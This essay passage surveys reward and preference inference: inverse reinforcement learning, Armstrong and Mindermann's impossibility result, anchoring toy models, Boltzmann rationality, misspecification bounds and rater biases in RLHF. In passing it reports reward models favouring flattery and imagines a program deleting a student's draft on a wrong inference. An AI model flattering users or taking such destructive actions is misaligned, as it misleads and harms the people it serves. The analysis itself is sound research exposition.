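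Inverse reinforcement learning applies revealed preference in a new setting and has the same weakness. Programs usually assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the program still infers a definite reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that this may not be the person's own.

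Some ambiguity remains even if the assumption is right. Suppose a woman's rewards rise by 5 whenever she enters a shop and fall by 5 whenever she leaves. If she plans ahead and doesn't discount the future, she will behave as before, because the changes cancel out on every visit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that a program can't rule out such changes, however much behaviour it observes in one environment.

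### One behaviour, many explanations

Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a worse problem, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person with two parts: a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which is the procedure, rational or biased, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The result is her *policy* π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

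π = p(R)

The observer sees only the policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to work out both p and R from π, which is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

Suppose the buyer always takes milk chocolate when she could have dark. At least three explanations fit:

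| Planner | Reward function | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Milk chocolate |
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Reversed: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Anything but milk chocolate |

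The same three explanations fit any other behaviour, including anchoring. Suppose she offers $25 for chocolates after thinking of the number 60, and $16 after thinking of the number 4. If she is a perfect planner, she wants her offer to depend on the number in exactly this way.

Every possible reward function fits every possible policy. For any policy π, there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, so no reward function conflicts with what the observer saw. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. A program has to start with some assumption about how people go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, and no amount of choice data can supply it.

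Guessing the reward function can lead to a large loss. Suppose a machine has to bring the buyer milk or dark chocolate, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. At worst, she gets a chocolate worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. A machine that always brings milk could lose her 2 every time. One that tosses a coin could lose her 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, which Tom Everitt and his co-authors had proved. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

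The observer may not know what the person believes either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world. When Norma took the yellow box, she could have wanted pears, or wanted bananas and misremembered what was inside.

### Why simplicity may not help

Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that odd explanations of behaviour, such as a reward for doing exactly what one does, are simple too, even though a taste for chocolate plus a weakness for anchors sounds simpler. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

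The shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function fitting the buyer's behaviour gives the simplest explanation of that behaviour. With one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, the program produces her policy, so her policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else, then take the highest score", produces one of the odd explanations. If the simplest explanation is a million bits long and the two added instructions take 100 bits in total, each odd explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

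A sensible explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R, then −p applied to −R does the same as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. If the sensible explanation is that the buyer loves chocolate and is fairly good at getting it, the opposite is that she hates chocolate and is equally bad at avoiding it.

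These arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation can be written in a single symbol and all the others take millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A bigger gap in the argument is that an explanation can be nearly the simplest and still be far less likely than the simplest. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, Occam's razor might still pick it out. To show that the razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be longer than the odd ones, which they only conjecture.

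Their first reason is that a sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail, such as how much more an anchor affects one person's price for chocolate than her price for wine. Their second is that it depends on judgements that differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, as when people changed their minds about the Allais problem after reading an argument. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour, so an observer can't extract them from behaviour alone.

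That doesn't establish the conjecture. Every explanation, including the odd ones, contains information that the behaviour lacks, because it singles out one of the many ways the behaviour could have come about. If people really do pursue goals by a flawed procedure, describing the goals and the flaws could be the shortest way to generate everything they do. The odd explanations contain the whole policy, so they would have to include that description plus a few extra instructions.

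The same reasoning would threaten physics. Someone could claim that the laws of nature do nothing and that the starting conditions simply list everything that will ever happen, but few physicists would give up Occam's razor over that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories of gravity with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, whereas a machine would bring the buyer different chocolates depending on which theory of her wants it acted on. This explains why choosing the wrong theory matters more for preferences, but not why simplicity would lead to the wrong theory.

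A better reason to doubt that simplicity is enough is that the shortest program that generates human behaviour probably doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It might have dozens of parts for habits, moods and memories, and somebody would still have to decide which of them count as what the person wants. Infante and colleagues raised much the same difficulty when they denied that people have a rational agent inside them.

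Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, had other complaints. One objected that it contains no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Experiments aren't needed to prove that every reward function fits the behaviour, though they would help with the conjecture. The point about performance is fair when the aim is to imitate behaviour, as in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which looks only for rewards that lead to roughly the same behaviour as the true ones. But a program that imitates a buyer influenced by anchoring will overpay whenever she would.

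### The chocolate auction

In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a buyer at an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, buyers do best to bid what the good is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either high or low, and then offers milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour".

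Suppose milk chocolate is worth £3 to the buyer and dark is worth £1, and that anchoring moves her bids by £1 towards the number. She will bid:

| | After a high number | After a low number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, "sweet" | £4 | £2 |
| Dark, "sour" | £2 | £0 |

A buyer with no bias could make the same bids if she gained £1 of satisfaction from naming a price closer to a number she had just heard. If she values milk chocolate at £3, bidding £4 could make her overpay by at most £1, and bidding £2 could make her miss a bargain worth at most £1. The satisfaction makes up for the loss in either case, so neither bid is a mistake.

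A buyer who prefers dark chocolate could make the same bids. Suppose dark is worth £3 to her and milk £1, but the pleasant associations of "sweet" add £2 to her bids and the unpleasant associations of "sour" subtract £2. Before any anchoring, she bids £1 + £2 = £3 for milk and £3 − £2 = £1 for dark. A machine that treated these bids as her true preferences would bring her milk chocolate, leaving her £2 worse off than dark would.

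The words might also change how much she enjoys the chocolate, much as a placebo can work on people who know that it is one. That makes six explanations for the same four bids:

| Taste apart from the words | Effect of the number | Effect of the words | Better chocolate for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers milk | Bias | None | Milk |
| Prefers milk | Satisfaction | None | Milk |
| Prefers dark | Bias | Bias | Dark |
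| Prefers dark | Satisfaction | Bias | Dark |
| Prefers dark | Bias | Changes her enjoyment | Milk if she hears the words, dark if not |
| Prefers dark | Satisfaction | Changes her enjoyment | Milk if she hears the words, dark if not |

### Letting the buyer choose the number

One test is to let the buyer choose which number the announcer mentions. If she enjoys naming prices close to that number, Armstrong expects her to pick a low one, so that she can get that enjoyment while bidding less. If she is biased and knows it, she should pick the amount she would have bid without an anchor, so that the anchor doesn't change her bid. If she is biased and doesn't know it, she might pick any number.

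Suppose someone asks a buyer to choose a number before she bids on milk chocolate, and she picks £3. A perfectly rational buyer would do the same if she valued the chocolate at £3 and enjoyed naming her real valuation whenever she was asked for a number. So even this choice, which looks like good evidence of a bias, can be explained without one.

Armstrong argues that the extra taste seems absurd to most people only because we already assume a lot about how people treat money. We assume that they want more of it, value a pound saved on chocolate as much as any other pound, and are reasonably good at keeping their money. We also assume that they either recognise the anchoring bias and correct for it, or think the number doesn't matter. These are assumptions about what people want and how rational they are, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. Similarly, changing "sour" to "full-bodied"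 is a useful test only for someone who already knows that "full-bodied" sounds nicer.

Armstrong also claims that full rationality will always explain the data better than a mixture of biases and preferences, because it is simpler. This claim depends on the unproved conjecture, and in the auction the rational explanation needs a new taste each time the experimenter adds a test. The more modest point, that behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference, is sound. The test separates the explanations for anyone who accepts ordinary assumptions about money. Economists have good reasons to accept those assumptions, but the reasons don't come from the bids.

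### Looking inside the buyer

If two buyers behave identically, an observer might still tell them apart by how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls.

Alice may call because she wants to win and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could find her aim by reading the code. She would be playing for money if the code estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above half. She would be playing to flatter Bob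 if the code estimated that chance from his behaviour and called when it was below half.

Armstrong later applied this idea to anchoring. An agent watches a film in which someone wonders what to pay for a bar of chocolate and spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. The agent then says it would pay £1 for the same bar after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another film, someone bites into the bar and shows whether it contains nuts. The agent then offers £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them.

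The agent contains a *modeller* and an *assessor*, which both receive the film and the question. The modeller sends the assessor what seems relevant, the assessor returns a price, and the modeller outputs that price. After the film with the wheel, the modeller sends only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth, but the price still changes because the assessor also received the film. After the film with the nuts, the modeller sends the question and whether the bar contains nuts.

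Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to what the agent wants. The wheel changes the price but isn't on the modeller's list, so its effect is a bias, while the effect of the nuts, which are on the list, is probably a preference.

He also describes a reversed agent that names the same prices. Its modeller passes along the wheel's result but leaves out the nuts.

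| Agent | Wheel | Nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Not passed on: bias | Passed on: preference |
| Reversed | Passed on: preference | Not passed on: bias |

Armstrong accepts the verdict on the reversed agent, but says the agent isn't human. In *Three anchorings* he also accepts that if we judge what agents want by looking inside them, two agents can behave identically in every situation and still want different things.

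The proposal does well on some cases it wasn't designed for. Erna, who declined the last apple, presumably had in mind that it was the last one, so her choice counts as a preference. If the rude seller's buyer considers his manners and decides that they matter, her lower offer expresses a preference, but if they lower her offer only by putting her in a bad mood, it reflects a bias.

Other cases are harder. A buyer might enjoy a pinch of salt in her chocolate without noticing it. The salt would affect her assessor but not appear on her modeller's list, so the rule would classify her enjoyment as a bias. If she takes £100 as a sign that the bar is luxurious, her modeller will pass on "probably luxurious". Her higher offer then depends on a belief about quality, and the rule cannot check whether that belief is true.

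### What people already know about each other

To use this rule on a person, someone has to find the modeller and the assessor in a brain, where nothing has a label. The impossibility result then returns in another form, because an observer could label almost the whole brain "planner" and leave a trivial part as "preferences", which is the indifferent planner again. Someone could also challenge the rule itself by arguing that the modeller contains only the story a person tells herself, and that whatever moves the assessor is what she really cares about. The wheel's influence would then reveal a preference, even though the wiring is the same.

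Armstrong's answer is to rely on how people understand each other. Most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He thinks such judgements tend to agree because people judge others in much the same way as they judge themselves. He therefore assumes that people's judgements of each other's preferences and rationality are evidence about both. This assumption favours the human-like agent over the reversed one, because hardly anyone believes that people have a considered preference for wheels and an irrational weakness for nuts.

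For anchoring, this comes close to assuming the answer. People already regard anchoring as a bias, and the rule counts their opinion as evidence that it is one. Their agreement could be well founded, since people know from experience what it is like to choose, but it could also be a shared error. People also agree least in cases where a verdict would be most useful. They disagree about the rude seller, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

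A machine would also have to learn these shared judgements. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario where people label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and the machine learns enough from them to make sense of psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, so the machine would already need to understand people in order to learn how to understand them. Anchoring gives him some reason for pessimism, because it has almost the same form as a taste and looks very different from hindsight bias or racial bias. *What are biases, anyway?* makes the related point that the word "bias" covers such different things that no toy model represents them all.

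In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested that a machine might need fewer labels if it compared what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should affect both, so where the two differ, a bias may be responsible. That could work well for the buyer who overpays after hearing 94 and is annoyed to learn why. It helps less with Norma, who approves of salad and eats pizza, because the comparison doesn't show whether the bias affects what she approves of or what she eats.

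## Learning values from biased choices

Behaviour alone can't separate bias from preference, so programs that learn from people's choices need an assumption about people's mistakes. Usually the assumption is that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones.

### The Boltzmann rule

Computer scientists call this *Boltzmann rationality*, and economists call it logit choice. The probability that a person takes action a is:

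P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward she can expect from taking action a and choosing well afterwards, and the sum covers every action b open to her. The number β, which is unrelated to the β of present bias, measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose milk chocolate is worth 2 to a buyer, dark is worth 1, and β is 1. She takes milk with probability e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. A program runs this calculation backwards, so if she takes milk 73 times in 100, it infers that milk is worth 1 more to her than dark.

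The rule doesn't account for errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose salad is worth 1 more than pizza to Norma by her own standards, but at lunchtime she acts as if pizza were worth 2 more than it is. She takes pizza 73% of the time, so the program infers that pizza is worth 1 more to her than salad. Recording more lunches makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still infer the wrong values.

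Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such errors are harmless. If a person takes every available action at least occasionally, the Boltzmann rule identifies the best actions correctly if and only if the best action in each situation is the one the person takes most often. If Norma ate salad 60% of the time, the program would correctly infer that she wants salad, but it would put the difference at 0.4 instead of 1.

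The normative assumption is therefore that people usually do what is best for them. The program's designer makes this assumption, and it is wrong in the smoker's case.

### Writing the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues replaced this assumption with specific biases. Their program allows for people who have false beliefs or who divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly they discount the future. This discounting produces the same kind of reversal as the beta-delta model. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (110/32 ≈ $3.44 against 100/31 ≈ $3.23), but on the thirtieth day the $100 is worth more than the $110, which is still a day away and so is valued at 110/2 = $55.

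They tested the program on a map with several places to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she stops there for a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. Alice's behaviour makes sense if she prefers the café but fails to foresee the temptation, and Beth's makes sense if she foresees it. Alternatively, Beth might have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. The program considers many combinations of values, beliefs and biases, and calculates how probable each is, given the route.

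In one test, the program was given three trips by the same person. Two ended at the donut shop, and on the third the person took the long way round to the café. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model present bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as a random error. The detour is good evidence that the person preferred the café, because someone who simply liked donuts best would have no reason to avoid the shop.

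Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare with the program's, so they asked 50 people, 54% of whom thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program, but with so few participants, people in general could easily be evenly split. A separate experiment with 120 people gave clearer results. Participants who knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen earlier trips to the café, rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. Without that background, people favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary tastes.

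The program assumes that the undiscounted value of a meal is what the person wants and that discounting is a bias, which is much the same as the long-run criterion. The researchers made this assumption themselves, with some support from ordinary people's judgements. They named finding a better standard than those judgements as a priority for later work.

Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a program that allows only for excessive discounting of the future might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft to let the student do more of that writing.

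### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by having a neural network learn how people turn aims into actions. They simulated twelve kinds of walker on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each grid. Some kinds were present-biased, short-sighted, or wrong about their chances of slipping, and half of the twelve also made random errors. The network learned from 8,000 examples.

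They tried two methods. In one, they gave the network the walker's aims in 7,000 examples and had it infer them in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it none of the aims, but started it as a model of a rational walker and then adjusted that model to fit the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone could collect by planning well with the inferred aims.

| Simulated walker | Assume no errors | Assume random errors | Learn from some known aims | Learn, starting from rationality |
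|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Present-biased and naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Present-biased and naive, with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either no errors or random ones, but the network's planning was imprecise. For a perfectly rational walker, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while learning from known aims recovered 86.9%. The exact calculation recovered 96.1% for the naive present-biased walker, even though it wrongly treated that walker as rational. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was smaller than the loss from imprecise planning.

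Both methods still need a normative assumption. The first assumes that somebody knows what the person wants in some tasks, and that the person makes the same kinds of errors in the remaining tasks. The second assumes that the person is close to rational. When the researchers removed the rational starting point, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

For anchoring, it is hard to find cases where people's aims are known. A random number is unlikely to change what people would pay for a $20 note, because everyone knows what it is worth. Shah and colleagues also accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so even a good measurement of one anchoring effect might not apply to chocolates.

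### When a bias reveals more

A known bias can make people's values easier to learn. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small decision problems. For every kind except loss aversion, a program that accounted for the bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, at some strength of the bias.

In the driving test, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the program has to work out which of four sets of aims she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her aims. One who plans three steps ahead merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she does. Identifying the driver's aims with certainty would take ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units of information. The program gained 0.70 units from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 from the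 one who planned five, and only 0.004 from the one who planned seven.

The same thing could happen with anchoring. Suppose we know that a high number adds £1 to what a buyer will pay and a low number subtracts £1. If she buys a £2 bar after both numbers, it is worth at least £3 to her. If she buys it only after the high number, it is worth between £1 and £3, and if she never buys it, less than £1. An unbiased buyer's choices would show only whether the bar was worth at least £2 to her. Random errors can help too. If the Boltzmann rule is right, we can work out how strongly a buyer prefers milk chocolate when she chooses it 73% of the time, but not when she always chooses it.

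These gains depend on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random error could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the program's initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often still better than assuming random error. They had no independent way to find out what real people want, so they used simulated people whose rewards they specified themselves. Those rewards determined which choices counted as biased.

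### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, and even a small inaccuracy can matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have very different aims from the ones it infers. But their proof relies on the person's behaviour differing from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely with real biases.

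They also proved a more hopeful result for behaviour that satisfies a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under that condition:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between actual and modelled behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. In one test, ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program's estimates improved as the researchers brought its model closer to how people really flew. But everyone agreed that the aim was to reach the pad, so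 the crashes were clearly mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also objected to how Hong and colleagues measure errors, because a slight liking for chocolate and a slight dislike of it are close as numbers but call for opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead compared how reward functions rank possible courses of action, on a scale where 0 means the rankings are identical. They proved that if a program assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which they call very large. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct rate would lead to nearly correct rankings.

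Such a small error can matter for the shopper whose rewards for entering and leaving a shop cancel out. If she multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step she has to wait, a reward of 4,500 for entering cancels a penalty of 5,000 for leaving one step later, because 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500. But if the right factor is 0.89, the penalty counts for only 4,450, and each visit gains her 50, which could outweigh everything else she wants.

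This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often programs make such errors. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a program considers might prevent some of them. For instance, a designer could rule out huge rewards for walking into shops. But that limit is another normative assumption, and it does harm if it excludes what the person really wants. The designer also can't look up the right discount rate, since estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

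### Raters who compare answers

Developers of AI chatbots now face the same problem with a different kind of choice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare two answers and say which is better. A *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Boltzmann rule with two options:

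P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer answer A 75% of the time, its score r_A comes out ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than r_B.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the same 75% can arise in different ways. Raters may have a weak preference for A, in which case training on their answers can be defensible. But they may have no view, or may be responding to the wording or order of the answers. If raters with no view always pick the first answer, and A appears first in 75% of the comparisons, A's score is still 1.1 higher.

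Developers can check for this by showing each pair equally often in both orders. A's share would then fall to 50%. The check assumes that an answer's place on the screen is unrelated to its quality, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Length is much harder to classify, because changing the length of an answer usually changes what is in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters may have a "baseline preference or bias for longer responses", but doesn't specify which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the effect of length as a source of error and recommends evaluations that control for it. It also notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds verbose.

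Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, of which 0.2 reflects detail that users want and 0.3 reflects raters being impressed by length. An answer 300 words longer than its rival gains 1.5 points. Leaving the effect in overrates the longer answer by 0.9 points, but removing it completely underrates that answer by 0.6. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would measure the 0.5 more precisely without showing how much of it comes from useful detail and how much from length alone.

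According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), anchoring and framing may affect raters too, and raters may neglect long-term consequences. The proposed remedy is to alter β, which sets how rational the training assumes people to be. Changing β by the same amount for every comparison would only rescale the scores, leaving the answers in the same order. Using a lower β for suspect comparisons makes them count for less when they conflict with others, but someone has to decide which ones are suspect. The paper's standard is deliberative reasoning, so it makes the normative assumption that people's considered judgements are better evidence of what they want than their quick ones.

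*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the conditions in which raters work. Many are paid contractors in managed production systems, and if their working conditions change which answers they pick, the reward model will be trained on the change as if it reflected the answers themselves. The paper presents this as a plausible effect that researchers should test, not an established one. Researchers could have the same people judge the same answers early and late in a shift. If the judgements differed, they would still have to decide which to trust, though most people would presumably choose those made when the raters were fresh.

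Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives this as a possible reason why reward models favour flattery. It mentions learning a model of human biases, which Shah and colleagues tried in 2019, but calls this ambitious. When the opinion is about facts, a developer can check whether the rater was right. But a rater may prefer an answer about how to live because it flatters her or because it reflects her values, and the developer can't tell which from her choice alone.

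### What engagement leaves out

Online platforms learn from choices such as what users click on and how long they stay, which users do not make in order to teach the platform. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that aims to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. In the model, people's choices in the moment can conflict with what they want, so they may have long sessions that do them little good.

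Suppose a woman watches ten cooking videos. Each is worth 2 to her and takes time she values at 1, so she ends up 10 better off. If the platform adds better recipes, she watches fifteen videos of the same value and ends up 15 better off. If it instead ends each video on a cliffhanger, she watches thirty, but each is worth only 0.8 to her, so she ends up 6 worse off than if she had watched nothing (30 × (0.8 − 1) = −6). The cliffhangers increase viewing time far more than the recipes do, so a platform that treated viewing time as a measure of value would choose them.

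Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether higher engagement helps users depends on what the platform changes to get it. Their model also allows engagement to rise steadily until people suddenly quit. In the example, the woman might keep watching for weeks, during which the platform's data would indicate only success, before she realises how the app is affecting her evenings and deletes it.

The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much of people's viewing is like this. The modellers also assume that users' considered view of their time online reflects what they really want, and that the pull of the next video does not. The regret many users seem to feel gives this assumption some support. It is easy to accept for the cliffhangers, but a woman who regrets an evening of comedy because she thinks she should have been working may have enjoyed it as much as she expected to. The platform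 could ask her the next day whether the evening was worth it, but it would then have to decide whether to rely on her answer or her viewing record.
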